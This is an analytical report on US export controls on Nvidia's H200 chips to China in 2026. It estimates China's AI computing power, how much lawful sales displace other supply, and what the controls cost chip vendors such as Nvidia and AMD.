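Beijing's restrictions are the simplest explanation for why Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China. China had largely refused to accept the chips before then, according to Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET researcher quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had little reason to send more while its customers were waiting to import those already in Hong Kong.

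American politics may have influenced the timing. BIS issued its remote-access rule on 16 November, and Nvidia formed a board committee on national security and export controls the day it announced the halt. These events gave the company reasons to avoid controversial sales to China, but the announcement does not show how much they mattered.

Criticism of the licences grew when the House committee published them two days later. According to figures in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD had together received approval for 272,000 chips, 31% of the total. All four were on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the Pentagon had added some of the buyers only after BIS approved their licences.

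Nvidia's applications also named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, called suspected smuggling fronts. Nvidia and AMD had rated the risk of diversion as low in every application. Mast did not know whether BIS had approved sales to the two companies. If it did, some chips sold under licence might have gone to users BIS would have rejected.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the committee released its data. They spoke warmly of each other but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China, in its account of the meeting, promised more cooperation on AI and said the two sides should manage disagreements they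 could not settle immediately. The article adds that China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month, which gave Beijing something to bargain with. The leaders had already extended their trade truce until 10 January 2027 and expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November after Trump intervened, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Huang had been the most prominent advocate of selling to China, so his return makes it more likely that sales there will resume. However, several congressional committees are investigating him and the diversion of Nvidia's chips.

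If the stock in Hong Kong is as large as reported, Beijing could let Chinese companies receive many more H200s without new shipments from Nvidia. About 40,000 entered the mainland in roughly three months from August 2026. At that pace, the remaining 600,000 would take almost four years to enter.

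## How much a looser licence adds to China's computing power

If all the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong reached Chinese companies, they would increase China's computing power by about a fifth, provided buyers didn't cut back on other computing power. The real increase would be smaller, because some buyers would smuggle less, rent less or order fewer Chinese chips. The roughly 40,000 H200s that entered the mainland by autumn 2026 added at most 1.4%.

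### What China had before the H200s arrived

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had about 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e), with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The estimate leaves out the H200 because approval of Chinese orders for it was still pending.

| Route | Median (H100e) | Range (H100e) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
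| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Rented compute | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |

Lawful imports include about 198,000 A100s, or 62,000 H100e, that Chinese companies bought before the first controls. Huawei made more than three quarters of the domestic computing power. Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head made the second most, about 70,000 H100e.

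The low and high ends of the range for the total are almost exactly the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends. The total would reach either extreme only if all four estimates were far off in the same direction. If their errors are unrelated, the range for the total should be narrower, although the range for rented compute is itself probably too narrow.

Other researchers' figures change the total only moderately. It rises to about 3.05 million H100e using Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 for smuggling, and falls to about 2.5 million using King's lower bound of 670,000 for rented compute.

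A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that puts the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). If these are 16-bit operations, the figure comes to 1.6 million H100e, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for the three routes that bring chips into China. If they are 8-bit operations, it comes to only 800,000.

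ChinaTalk's second estimate, which also comes to 2.8 million, starts from the work that Chinese AI systems do. Chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and other services would keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. ChinaTalk assumes that inference chips are busy 55% of the time, so these services need about 431,000. It puts training at 298 million H100e-hours a year, based partly on the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and including a 50% increase for likely underreporting. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% of capacity, training needs another 128,000.

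The sum is 558,000, which ChinaTalk divides by 20%, its guess at the share of chips in use. Dividing by 30% instead would give 1.9 million, and dividing by 10% would give 5.6 million.

This calculation seems to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes chips waiting between requests or between training runs, and the 20% is also meant to allow for idle chips. On average, only 237,000 H100e are doing inference at any moment, and about 34,000 are training. Dividing the sum, 271,000, by 20% gives 1.4 million, about half of ChinaTalk's figure. The match between its two estimates therefore only weakly supports the total.

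Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that China already has enough computing power to build the most advanced AI. According to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, he said that AI work can run on many chips in parallel, so China could make up for weaker chips by using four or ten times as many. If he is right, more H200s would matter little. But someone has to make those extra chips, and the best ones are scarce. ChinaTalk says China may have plenty of computing power for inference while a shortage of good chips still slows its training. Understanding AI cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much computing power as the entire Chinese AI industry.

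### What a delivered chip replaces

Broken down by route, with every quantity in H100e, the effect of new lawful sales is:

net addition = lawful chips delivered − smuggled chips displaced − rented chips displaced − domestic chips displaced

The right comparison is with what would have happened without the sales, which may differ from what happened the year before.

Displacement depends on how buyers and other suppliers react to the price. When more chips arrive, the price falls. Some smugglers then stop, because the trade no longer pays, and some buyers use more chips than they could afford before. For a given fall in price:

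share displaced = fall in other supply ÷ (fall in other supply + rise in chips used)

If a 10% lower price led smugglers to bring in 20,000 fewer chips and raised the total number in use by 80,000, buyers would be using 100,000 more lawful chips. One fifth of those would replace smuggled chips, and the rest would add to China's computing power.

If a supplier's output does not respond to price, new imports displace none of it. This is probably true of Huawei in the short run, because it can make only as many chips as it has memory for. Similarly, a company with a five-year lease on a foreign cluster can't easily give it up when H200s become available.

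Beijing could reduce displacement further by requiring companies to buy domestic chips with each H200, which it considered in January 2026. Each imported chip would then bring an order to Huawei or another Chinese chipmaker. But if those chipmakers were already selling everything they could make, the rule would only change who got their chips.

The remote-access rule of November 2026 can increase how much computing power an H200 purchase adds when the H200s replace rented chips. Suppose the rule cuts Tencent off from 15,000 chips in Japan, and Tencent replaces them with H200s in China. Its total may not grow, but the H200s still add their full computing power compared with what Tencent would have had without them, because it would have lost the Japanese chips anyway. Before the rule, Tencent might have let a lease expire because of the same purchase, which would then have added much less.

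The location of the chips also matters, because ByteDance and Tencent had to keep most of their H200 allowance outside the mainland. H200s in a Malaysian data centre are a closer substitute for chips rented in Malaysia than H200s in Shanghai would be, because companies can use the Malaysian H200s and the rented chips for the same work under the same Chinese data rules.

### Three cases for 600,000 H200s

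The following cases use illustrative rates, not measured ones. Each assumes that Chinese companies receive 600,000 H200s, or 600,000 H100e, and use all of them.

| Case | Smuggled chips displaced | Rented chips displaced | Domestic chips displaced | Net addition (H100e) | Increase on 2.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage continues | 10% | 0% | 0% | 540,000 | 19% |
| Partial replacement | 25% | 10% | 5% | 360,000 | 13% |
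| Strong replacement | 35% | 20% | 20% | 150,000 | 5% |

The amount of supply available to displace limits the displacement rates. In the partial replacement case, smuggling falls by 150,000 H100e, which is about a year's smuggling of pre-Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 includes roughly 140,000 H100e of these chips, which H200s could replace directly. Strong replacement would also require some Blackwell buyers to accept H200s instead.

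There is reason to doubt that many Chinese companies would buy the H200. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading open-weight Chinese models, which suggest that they were trained on Blackwells. The patterns cannot show whether the developers smuggled the chips or rented them. Either way, a company that already trains on Blackwells would probably see the H200 as a step down.

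Some evidence suggests that lawful chips displace smuggled ones, but none of it gives a reliable rate. Chinese distributors noticed a fall in smuggling after the H20 reversal but gave no figures for it. ChinaTalk assumed in its simulation that the H20 ban would increase smuggling, so using the result as evidence for the displacement rate would be circular.

Nobody has published evidence on how many rented chips the H200 would replace. It would probably replace few at first because the leases are long, but it could replace many more over several years, since companies can decline to renew.

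The evidence is strongest for domestic chips, and it suggests a replacement rate near zero in the first year. In the strong-replacement case, Chinese manufacturers lose 120,000 H100e of output, about 14% of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei would have to leave that many chips unsold or unmade even though its customers are complaining of a shortage.

The first case is therefore the most plausible for a single year, though smuggling might fall further than it does in that case. Displacement should also rise with the number of chips. A company that wants 100,000 H200s and receives 10,000 still needs all it can get from other suppliers, but one that receives 90,000 can be more selective.

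Deliveries in 2026 were at the low end. By 19 August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, and a few other companies expected similar shipments, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Four companies receiving that many would account for all 40,000. At the rates in the three cases, those chips added 10,000 to 36,000 H100e, or 0.4 to 1.3%. CNA reported that grey-market prices had tripled in a year, which also suggests that the deliveries did little to relieve the shortage.

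### The Institute for Progress model

In December 2025 the Institute for Progress estimated how H200 exports would affect the computing power that the United States and China each gain from chips produced in 2026. Without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much as China. With unrestricted H200 exports, it would gain only 1.2 to 6.7 times as much.

| Scenario | American advantage, 8-bit calculations | American advantage, 4-bit where the institute expects it |
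|---|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 21 times | 49 times |
| Unrestricted H200 exports, mildest case | 4.0 times | 6.7 times |
| Unrestricted H200 exports, most severe case | 1.3 times (1.2 in the summary) | 2.1 times |

The columns differ because Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. A B300 does three times as many 4-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones. The H200 has no 4-bit mode. The institute counted about 70% of American production, mostly Nvidia chips and some of Google's, as able to benefit from 4-bit calculation. Tripling the speed of 70% of the chips makes the total about 2.4 times as large, which explains most of the difference between 21 and 49.

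The 4-bit column is probably too favourable to the United States. When the institute published its study, no leading company was known to be training with 4-bit arithmetic in a way that gained its full speed. The institute also assumed that Huawei's chips could not do 4-bit calculations, but according to Epoch AI, Huawei's Ascend 950, which entered mass production in early 2026, does them twice as fast as 8-bit ones. Epoch AI expects the 950 to make up about 70% of Huawei's units that year. With that mix, the 49 would fall to about 30.

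The second cause of the wide range is Chinese demand. China gains more computing power if its companies buy a larger share of Nvidia's output, and state subsidies of up to $15 billion pay for more chips. The third cause is whether chipmakers can expand production. If they can't, making H200s for China means making fewer Blackwells for American buyers. The total computing power produced worldwide also falls, because a wafer of Blackwells provides more than a wafer of H200s.

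The model's starting point exaggerates the effect of H200 exports. The starting figure of 21 is for a scenario without smuggling, but the scenarios with H200 exports also include some Blackwells smuggled into China. Part of the drop from 21 to 4.0 therefore comes from smuggling, which a ban on H200s would not prevent.

A rough reconstruction separates the two effects. The institute's forecast of 4.34 million B300 equivalents from Nvidia, at 63% of American production, implies an American total of about 6.9 million. An advantage of 21 implies Chinese production of about 330,000. The institute's assumption for smuggling was 276,000 chips, and an H200 counts as about 0.4 of a B300. If the United States keeps everything that does not go to China, 8-bit calculations give:

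| Chips China receives, besides its own | China's total (B300 equivalents) | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 330,000 | 21 times |
| Smuggled chips only | 600,000 | 11 times |
| Smuggled chips and 40,000 H200s | 620,000 | 11 times |
| Smuggled chips and 600,000 H200s | 840,000 | 8 times |
| Smuggled chips and 850,000 H200s (the American cap) | 940,000 | 7 times |
| Smuggled chips and 2 million H200s | 1.4 million | 4.7 times |

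Adding the H200s that $15 billion in subsidies would buy lowers the last figure to about 4.1. That is close to the institute's 4.0, so the reconstruction is probably roughly accurate. But it ignores displacement. If the H200s reduced smuggling, the advantage would fall less than estimated here.

On these assumptions, smuggling changes the ratio more than 600,000 H200s would, and the 40,000 chips that arrived hardly change it. The institute's most severe scenarios also could not have happened under the rule that BIS adopted a month later, because its volume cap limited Nvidia to about 850,000 H200s. This is not a flaw in the model, which assumed unlimited exports, but the ratios of 1.2 to 6.7 do not reflect the policy that Washington chose or the deliveries that followed.

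The actual effect is smaller still, for two reasons. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, so the first deliveries probably took no capacity from Blackwell production in 2026. Epoch AI now expects Nvidia to make 23 million H100e in 2026, about twice the 11 million implied by the institute's figure, so a given number of H200s is a smaller share of Nvidia's output.

The ratios cover one year's chips and leave out American chips that Chinese companies rent. China's position looks better if we count all the computing power it can use. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100e is about 14% of Epoch AI's world estimate of 20 million, so the rest of the world has around six times as much as China.

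### A forecast for 2026 and its outcome

Grunewald, who estimated that 40,000 H200s reached the mainland, had earlier forecast where China would get its chips in 2026. He expected H200s to provide about 60% of the new computing power and domestically made Huawei chips about 25%, with the rest coming from smuggled chips and Huawei chips made illegally abroad. He put the total at 320,000 B300 equivalents, with a 90% chance that it would lie between 150,000 and 600,000. One data-centre campus that Oracle was building for OpenAI in Texas would hold about as much computing power as his central estimate.

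At 2.5 H100e per B300, the forecast translates as follows:

| Source | Share | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| H200s | 60% | 485,000 |
| Domestic Huawei chips | 25% | 200,000 |
| Smuggled chips and Huawei chips made abroad | 15% | 120,000 |
| Total | 100% | 810,000 |

Only about 8% of the expected H200s had arrived by the autumn. Grunewald had treated American approval as the main obstacle to sales, or at least given Beijing's restrictions too little weight. If the other sources had supplied the amounts Grunewald forecast, the H200's share would have been 11%.

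He also seems to have expected too little from Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that the company will make 880,000 H100e in 2026, more than four times his figure for its domestic production. The two figures are not fully comparable, because Epoch AI includes chips that contain smuggled or stockpiled foreign parts. Grunewald reasoned that a shortage of HBM would limit Huawei's output, but half of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate use other memory.

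Based on Epoch AI's figure for Huawei, H200 chips would have supplied only about a third of the total even if all 485,000 had arrived. With 40,000 chips, the share is about 4%.

Grunewald's forecast for the total may still prove right, even if China receives very few of the chips he expected to provide most of it. Epoch AI's 880,000 H100e, the 40,000 H200s and Grunewald's 120,000 for the remaining sources add up to just over 1 million H100e, or about 410,000 B300 equivalents. If smuggling continued at the rate Epoch AI estimated for 2025, the total would be about 550,000 B300 equivalents. Both totals are within his range.

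This does not show that Huawei's chips replaced the missing H200s. Huawei would probably have made nearly as many chips if all the H200s had arrived, because it had planned much of its production and stockpiled the memory for it before anyone knew how many H200s Beijing would let in.

### Whether American sales slow Chinese chipmakers

Supporters of the sales hope that H200s will draw customers away from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, which Beijing wants to prevent. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the new policy by saying that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem, according to Financial Express.

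Huawei's AI chip sales grew as Nvidia's share of the Chinese market shrank. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026) reports that the company expected its revenue from AI processors to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. The research firm Bernstein forecast a smaller fall, from 40% to 8%, according to MarketScale's *Nvidia's China AI chip share is forecast to collapse*.

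*On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, an article from the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, argues that uncertain access to American chips led Chinese companies to improve both their own chips and the efficiency of their models. The timing fits, but Beijing was also subsidising the industry and demand for AI was growing everywhere, so Huawei's revenue would probably have risen even if Nvidia had kept selling.

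Opponents of the sales reply that Huawei can already sell every chip it makes. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so together they would provide less than 4% of Nvidia's total computing power, or at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also puts the figure at about 4% for 2026.

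Memory is the main constraint, as Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's production shows:

| Huawei chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Logic dies are a smaller problem for Huawei than HBM. Patel and colleagues expected that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and estimated that very large-scale Ascend production would need at most 20,000. Huawei's HBM supply limits its output and does not depend on Alibaba's orders, so losing some of those orders would not reduce output.

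Supporters can answer that half of Huawei's chips no longer depend on HBM. The 950PR is designed for the first stage of inference, in which the chip processes the user's input and memory speed matters less. Huawei could perhaps make more of these chips if customers wanted them, in which case H200 imports would reduce its output. But most of the H200's value to Chinese companies is in training, and the 950PR is a poor replacement because its memory is slow and it is designed for one stage of inference. Huawei's published plans to 2029 also do not include more chips of this kind.

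Their argument about software is stronger. Epoch AI describes a possible cycle in which Chinese developers use Ascend chips because they can't get Nvidia's, find faults in the software, and help Huawei fix them. The better software then attracts more developers. Large H200 sales could interrupt this cycle even if Huawei lost no orders, because the most skilled developers would do their hardest work on Nvidia chips.

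The Institute for Progress doubts that American policy makes much difference to whether Chinese developers support Huawei, because Beijing can make them do so in any case. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips even though it already owned Nvidia chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but according to Epoch AI they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. So developers may work with Huawei even while they have access to American chips, though the failed attempt also shows why they would prefer the H200.

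Beijing's restrictions on the H200 in 2026 support the institute on this point, because they meant Nvidia could take few customers from Huawei even with an American licence. The dispute would matter more if Beijing fully opened the market. According to the institute, the H200 on paper provides only about 16% more arithmetic per dollar than the 910C, so price alone would not drive Huawei out. Huawei's less reliable software makes the practical gap larger.

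The two sides are also talking about different years. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make about 1 million H100e in 2028 using only Chinese HBM. If importing 600,000 H200s in 2026 cut that output by 10%, China would lose 100,000 H100e a year, and it would take six years for those losses to cancel the gain from the imports.

The same 10% could amount to far more computing power by 2030. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e that year in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory. Losing 10% of that would leave China with 1.2 to 1.8 million fewer H100e, two or three times what the H200s had added, and the H200s would be old by then.

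That outcome requires Chinese memory makers to expand enormously, and H200 sales seem unlikely to do much to stop them. CXMT uses only about 9% of its wafers for HBM in 2026, so its growth depends mainly on demand for ordinary memory. American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment affect its expansion, and SMIC's, more directly than H200 sales do. H200 sales would have to slow Huawei in another way, such as through software or chip design, and nobody has measured the size of that effect.

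## What the controls cost chip vendors

The H20 ban of April 2025 cost Nvidia billions of dollars, because the company had already paid for chips that hardly anyone outside China would buy. It may lose much less from later restrictions, since customers elsewhere want more chips than it can make. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the remote-access rule of November 2026 could still cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2027 by $44 billion to $62 billion, but Nvidia expects the rule not to affect its total revenue.

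### Lost sales and lost profit

A vendor's loss from export controls can mean its lost sales in China, its total lost sales or its lost profit. Total lost sales are smaller than lost sales in China if the vendor sells some of the chips barred from China to other customers. Lost profit is smaller than total lost sales if the vendor avoids the cost of making chips it can't sell.

A company with spare factory capacity is already serving every other customer who will pay its price, so a sale refused in China is simply lost. A company that can't make enough chips for everyone sends the refused chips to the next customer in the queue. Its loss is then:

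profit lost = chips refused × (profit per chip in China − profit per chip from the next buyer)

Suppose Chinese companies would buy 100,000 chips at $27,000 each, and each chip costs $9,000 to make. If the vendor can't make enough chips to meet demand, it can sell those chips to the next buyer for $25,000 each. The table also shows what happens if the vendor has to pay the US government 25% of the price Chinese companies pay, or $6,750 per chip.

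| Situation | Sales lost in China | Total sales lost | Profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity, no charge | $2.7 billion | $2.7 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Spare capacity, 25% charge | $2.7 billion | $2.7 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Production at its limit, no charge | $2.7 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Production at its limit, 25% charge | $2.7 billion | $0.2 billion | None; the vendor gains about $0.5 billion |

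The loss in China is the same in every row, but the change in profit ranges from a $1.8 billion loss to a small gain. In the last row, the vendor keeps $20,250 from a sale in China and $25,000 from a sale elsewhere, so it would choose to sell in China only if buyers there paid at least $33,333.

Nvidia pressed for permission to sell the H200 in China and accepted a 25% tariff. It may have had spare chips, expected Chinese buyers to pay more, or wanted to keep them as customers for later products.

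When different chips need the same scarce input, the vendor has to compare their profit per unit of that input. Suppose memory is the limit, and a Blackwell chip uses twice as much of it as an H200 and earns $30,000 in profit. Refusing to sell China 100,000 H200s then frees enough memory for 50,000 Blackwells, which earn $1.5 billion. The H200s would have earned $1.8 billion without the charge and $1.1 billion with it, so the charge again turns refusing the sale from a loss into a gain.

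None of this helps with chips that already exist. Nvidia's reported stock of 700,000 H200s was worth almost $19 billion at the Chinese price, but Nvidia might have had to cut the price to sell that many elsewhere.

### Nvidia's sales to China

China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 26% before the 2022 controls to 13% in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Over the same period Nvidia's annual revenue rose from about $27 billion to $130 billion, so its Chinese revenue more than doubled, from about $7 billion to $17 billion. China's share fell mostly because revenue elsewhere grew much faster, though the controls may well have limited growth in China.

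Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had dropped from 95% to 50% in four years, according to Trend's *Podiel Nvidie na čínskom trhu za štyri roky klesol o takmer polovicu*. A company can lose market share while its sales rise, if the market grows fast enough.

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips in the quarter to April 2025 before the licence requirement stopped sales, and could not ship another $2.5 billion, according to Computer Weekly's *Nvidia takes $4.5bn hit due to export restrictions*. Nvidia estimated it would lose about $8 billion in orders the following quarter.

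Nvidia also took a $4.5 billion charge, about 10% of its $44.1 billion in revenue, for H20 inventory and materials it had promised to buy. It had first warned of a $5.5 billion charge but found it could reuse some of the materials. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 61.0% with the charge and would have been 71.3% without it, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia posts record sales, but China sanctions take a multibillion-dollar toll*.

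Adding the $4.5 billion charge to the $10.5 billion of lost sales would count the written-off chips and materials twice. Suppose they were all Nvidia needed to fill those orders. Nvidia would have made a $6 billion profit on the orders, but instead it lost $4.5 billion. That left it $10.5 billion worse off, the same amount as the lost sales. If the ban had come before Nvidia bought anything, it would have lost only the $6 billion profit.

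Those lost orders may also overstate what a normal year in China was worth. The $7.1 billion Nvidia sold or meant to ship in one quarter and the $8 billion it expected to lose in the next amount to an annual rate of about $30 billion. But Chinese companies were buying ahead of a ban, so some of these orders would have reduced later ones. Huang's figure of $50 billion a year is higher. He also said the market could grow by 50% a year, according to Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025).

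AMD had the same problem on a smaller scale. It warned investors in April 2025 that the licence requirement for the MI308, its chip for China, could lead to charges of up to about $800 million.

| Quarter ending | Chips sold to China under the rules | Nvidia's total data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $4.6 billion of H20s | $39 billion |
| July 2025 | No H20s | $41.1 billion |
| October 2025 | About $50 million of H20s | $51.2 billion |
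| July 2026 | Few H200s | $89 billion |
| October 2026 | $2.4 billion of H200s and other Hopper chips | $107.6 billion |

Nvidia delivered no H200s to China from November 2025 to April 2026, the two quarters missing from the table. The October 2026 sales were only 2.2% of its data-centre revenue, and Nvidia then stopped the shipments.

H20 sales fell by $4 billion between the first two quarters in the table, but Nvidia's total sales of data-centre processors fell by only 1%, according to International Business Times' *AI Giant Nvidia Beats Earnings Expectations But Shares Fall*. Sales of other chips grew by almost as much as H20 sales fell. Most of that growth would probably have happened without the ban, because Nvidia was increasing its Blackwell deliveries. Nvidia also sold a small share of the blocked H20s, worth about $650 million, to one buyer outside China.

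Nvidia's forecasts for China have been inaccurate. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, said in August 2025 that H20 sales could reach $2 billion to $5 billion in the quarter to October if restrictions eased, Observer reported. Actual sales were about $50 million. She also said Washington had not yet published a regulation for collecting the 15% of those sales it wanted, but Beijing's opposition was the larger obstacle.

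The table also leaves out chips that reached Chinese users through other countries. Epoch AI estimates that 280,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2025. At $30,000 each, the first sale of those chips would have been worth $8.4 billion, more than Nvidia's H20 sales to China that year. Some of this money went to server makers, and the number of chips is very uncertain. Still, smuggling and foreign rental have probably made up for a good part of Nvidia's lost direct sales, and the remote-access rule threatens the rental revenue.

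### The forecast for 2027

The Vanguard USA (2026) reported that the Jefferies forecast applies to data-centre revenue in 2027. Kress, then interim chief executive, replied that the backlog of demand for chips such as Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, meant the new rules would not affect total revenue. Huang has since returned as chief executive and president, according to CityNews' *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, president* (2026), and Kress is chief financial officer again.

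Nvidia had been describing a shortage long before the rule. NVIDIA (2025) said in its results for the quarter to October 2025 that graphics processors for cloud companies were sold out. In August 2026 Kress told analysts "we are supply-constrained", according to Reuters' *Nvidia forecasts 70% sales growth in 2027*. She said customers' forecasts implied that revenue would double in the next fiscal year, but Nvidia expected enough supply for only 70% growth.

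In November, Nvidia raised that forecast to about 75%, according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*. Kress said on 1 December that the increase took the remote-access rule into account, according to *算力有買家、AI 支出未見頂 輝達財務長談資金與供電兩道關卡* in the Taiwanese newspaper 聯合新聞網. But Nvidia had received the rule only the evening before it announced its results, so it had little time to ask customers what they would do.

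These forecasts allow a rough test of Kress's claim. Nvidia's revenue for the fiscal year ending in January 2027 should exceed $400 billion, based on its results so far and its forecast for the last quarter. Using $400 billion:

| | Revenue in the following year |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's forecast, 75% growth | $700 billion |
| Customers' forecasts, 100% growth | $800 billion |
| Customers' forecasts minus Jefferies' $44 billion | $756 billion |
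| Customers' forecasts minus Jefferies' $62 billion | $738 billion |

Even if the rule removed $62 billion of demand, customers would still want $38 billion more than Nvidia planned to sell. Kress's claim and Jefferies' estimate of how much business the rule affects could therefore both be right.

However, if customers' forecasts were only about 5 to 7% too high, the remaining demand would no longer exceed Nvidia's planned sales. American cloud companies that expect a shortage have the same reason to exaggerate as the Chinese buyers of the RTX Pro 5500. The 100% figure also dates from August. When asked in December whether it still held, Kress gave no new number but said demand remained well above supply, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Says AI Demand Still Outstrips Supply Despite Export Controls*.

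Jefferies' figure looks high if it covers only chips that Chinese companies would have rented. The Institute for Progress expected China to add computing power equal to about 1.3 million H100s in 2027, about half of it through remote access, according to *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), a German article for investors. That half equals about 260,000 B300s, which would cost $13 billion at $50,000 each, including the rest of the server. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total computing power is about 1.6 times the institute's, which would raise the cost to only $21 billion.

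The forecast would make more sense if Jefferies also expected the licence requirement to delay sales to other customers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. *Nvidia vor den Zahlen* reports that before Nvidia's November results, the UBS analyst Timothy Arcuri saw up to 10% of revenue at risk from export controls. On revenue of $700 billion, that would be a similarly large $70 billion, but Nvidia would not necessarily lose all of it.

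Jefferies' figure would be a loss in total sales only if Nvidia could not sell the affected chips to anyone else during the year. Kress said in December that cloud companies that had planned to serve Chinese customers were largely finding other demand, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress says momentum intact after Jensen Huang drama*. This is plausible for a large American cloud company with data centres in many countries, but a small operator in Johor whose only tenant is Chinese has fewer options and may cancel its next order from Nvidia.

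Replacement buyers also need money, buildings and electricity. Kress said power for data centres planned for 2027 was largely arranged, but higher borrowing costs were making neoclouds reconsider how much they could build. Neoclouds are a much smaller part of Nvidia's business than the large cloud companies, so any cutbacks they make should not alone cause a shortfall of tens of billions.

Paperwork could delay sales even where demand is strong. According to MarketBeat, Nvidia was still waiting in December for customers to provide certificates about data-centre users, which it needs before it can ship their orders. Delivering a chip in February 2028 instead of December 2027 would reduce Nvidia's revenue in the year Jefferies looked at, but Nvidia would still make the sale.

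Fewer bidders could also mean lower prices. If losing customers with Chinese tenants forced Nvidia to charge 1% less on $700 billion of sales, it would lose $7 billion of revenue, almost all of it profit. A price cut seems unlikely while Nvidia has a waiting list, since it could already raise prices and still sell everything it makes.

We can't infer from Nvidia's share price which forecast investors believed. The rule came out in the same month that Nvidia's board removed and then reinstated Huang, and investors had many concerns besides Chinese tenants.

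The shortage will also not protect Nvidia indefinitely. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports that by October 2026 Nvidia had committed to buy $390 billion of supplies and production capacity, up from $279 billion three months earlier, mostly because of long-term memory contracts. Once that supply arrives, Nvidia may be able to make enough chips for every buyer, so losing a sale in China would again reduce its total sales. If demand elsewhere fell at the same time, Nvidia would still have to pay for the supplies but couldn't sell the extra chips in China.

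### Suppliers without a waiting list

Most companies affected by export controls don't have customers waiting to buy, as Nvidia does. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined what happened to American companies when BIS restricted one of their Chinese customers.

The researchers collected 732 Chinese companies, universities and other institutions that BIS had put on the Entity List and two similar lists. They matched these with a database of suppliers and customers to find the affected American companies. They compared each one with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry that did not supply a listed customer. The comparison ran from three years before the first restriction to three years after it.

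| Outcome | Effect on the affected American supplier |
|---|---|
| Share price over about a month | 2.5% below what market movements would predict |
| Revenue | Down 8.6% |
| Operating profit | Down by 25% of its average level |
| Employees | Down 6.6% |
| Capital spending | No significant change |

The fall in share prices reduced the average supplier's market value by $857 million, or about $130 billion in total across the 156 suppliers in the share-price sample. Banks also lent the affected companies less and charged them higher interest rates.

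Suppliers cut ties with unlisted Chinese customers as well as listed ones, perhaps because they feared further restrictions or thought the unlisted customers might pass goods on. They did not replace these customers with new ones in the United States or allied countries. The listed Chinese companies found new suppliers in China, and suppliers outside the United States that already served them earned more revenue.

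These results resemble the case in which a vendor has spare capacity and can't easily replace a lost sale. They are the best available evidence that export controls can hurt American suppliers for years, because the study tracks companies' revenue and compares them with similar companies. Nvidia's statements, by contrast, cover only Nvidia, which has a strong interest in the outcome.

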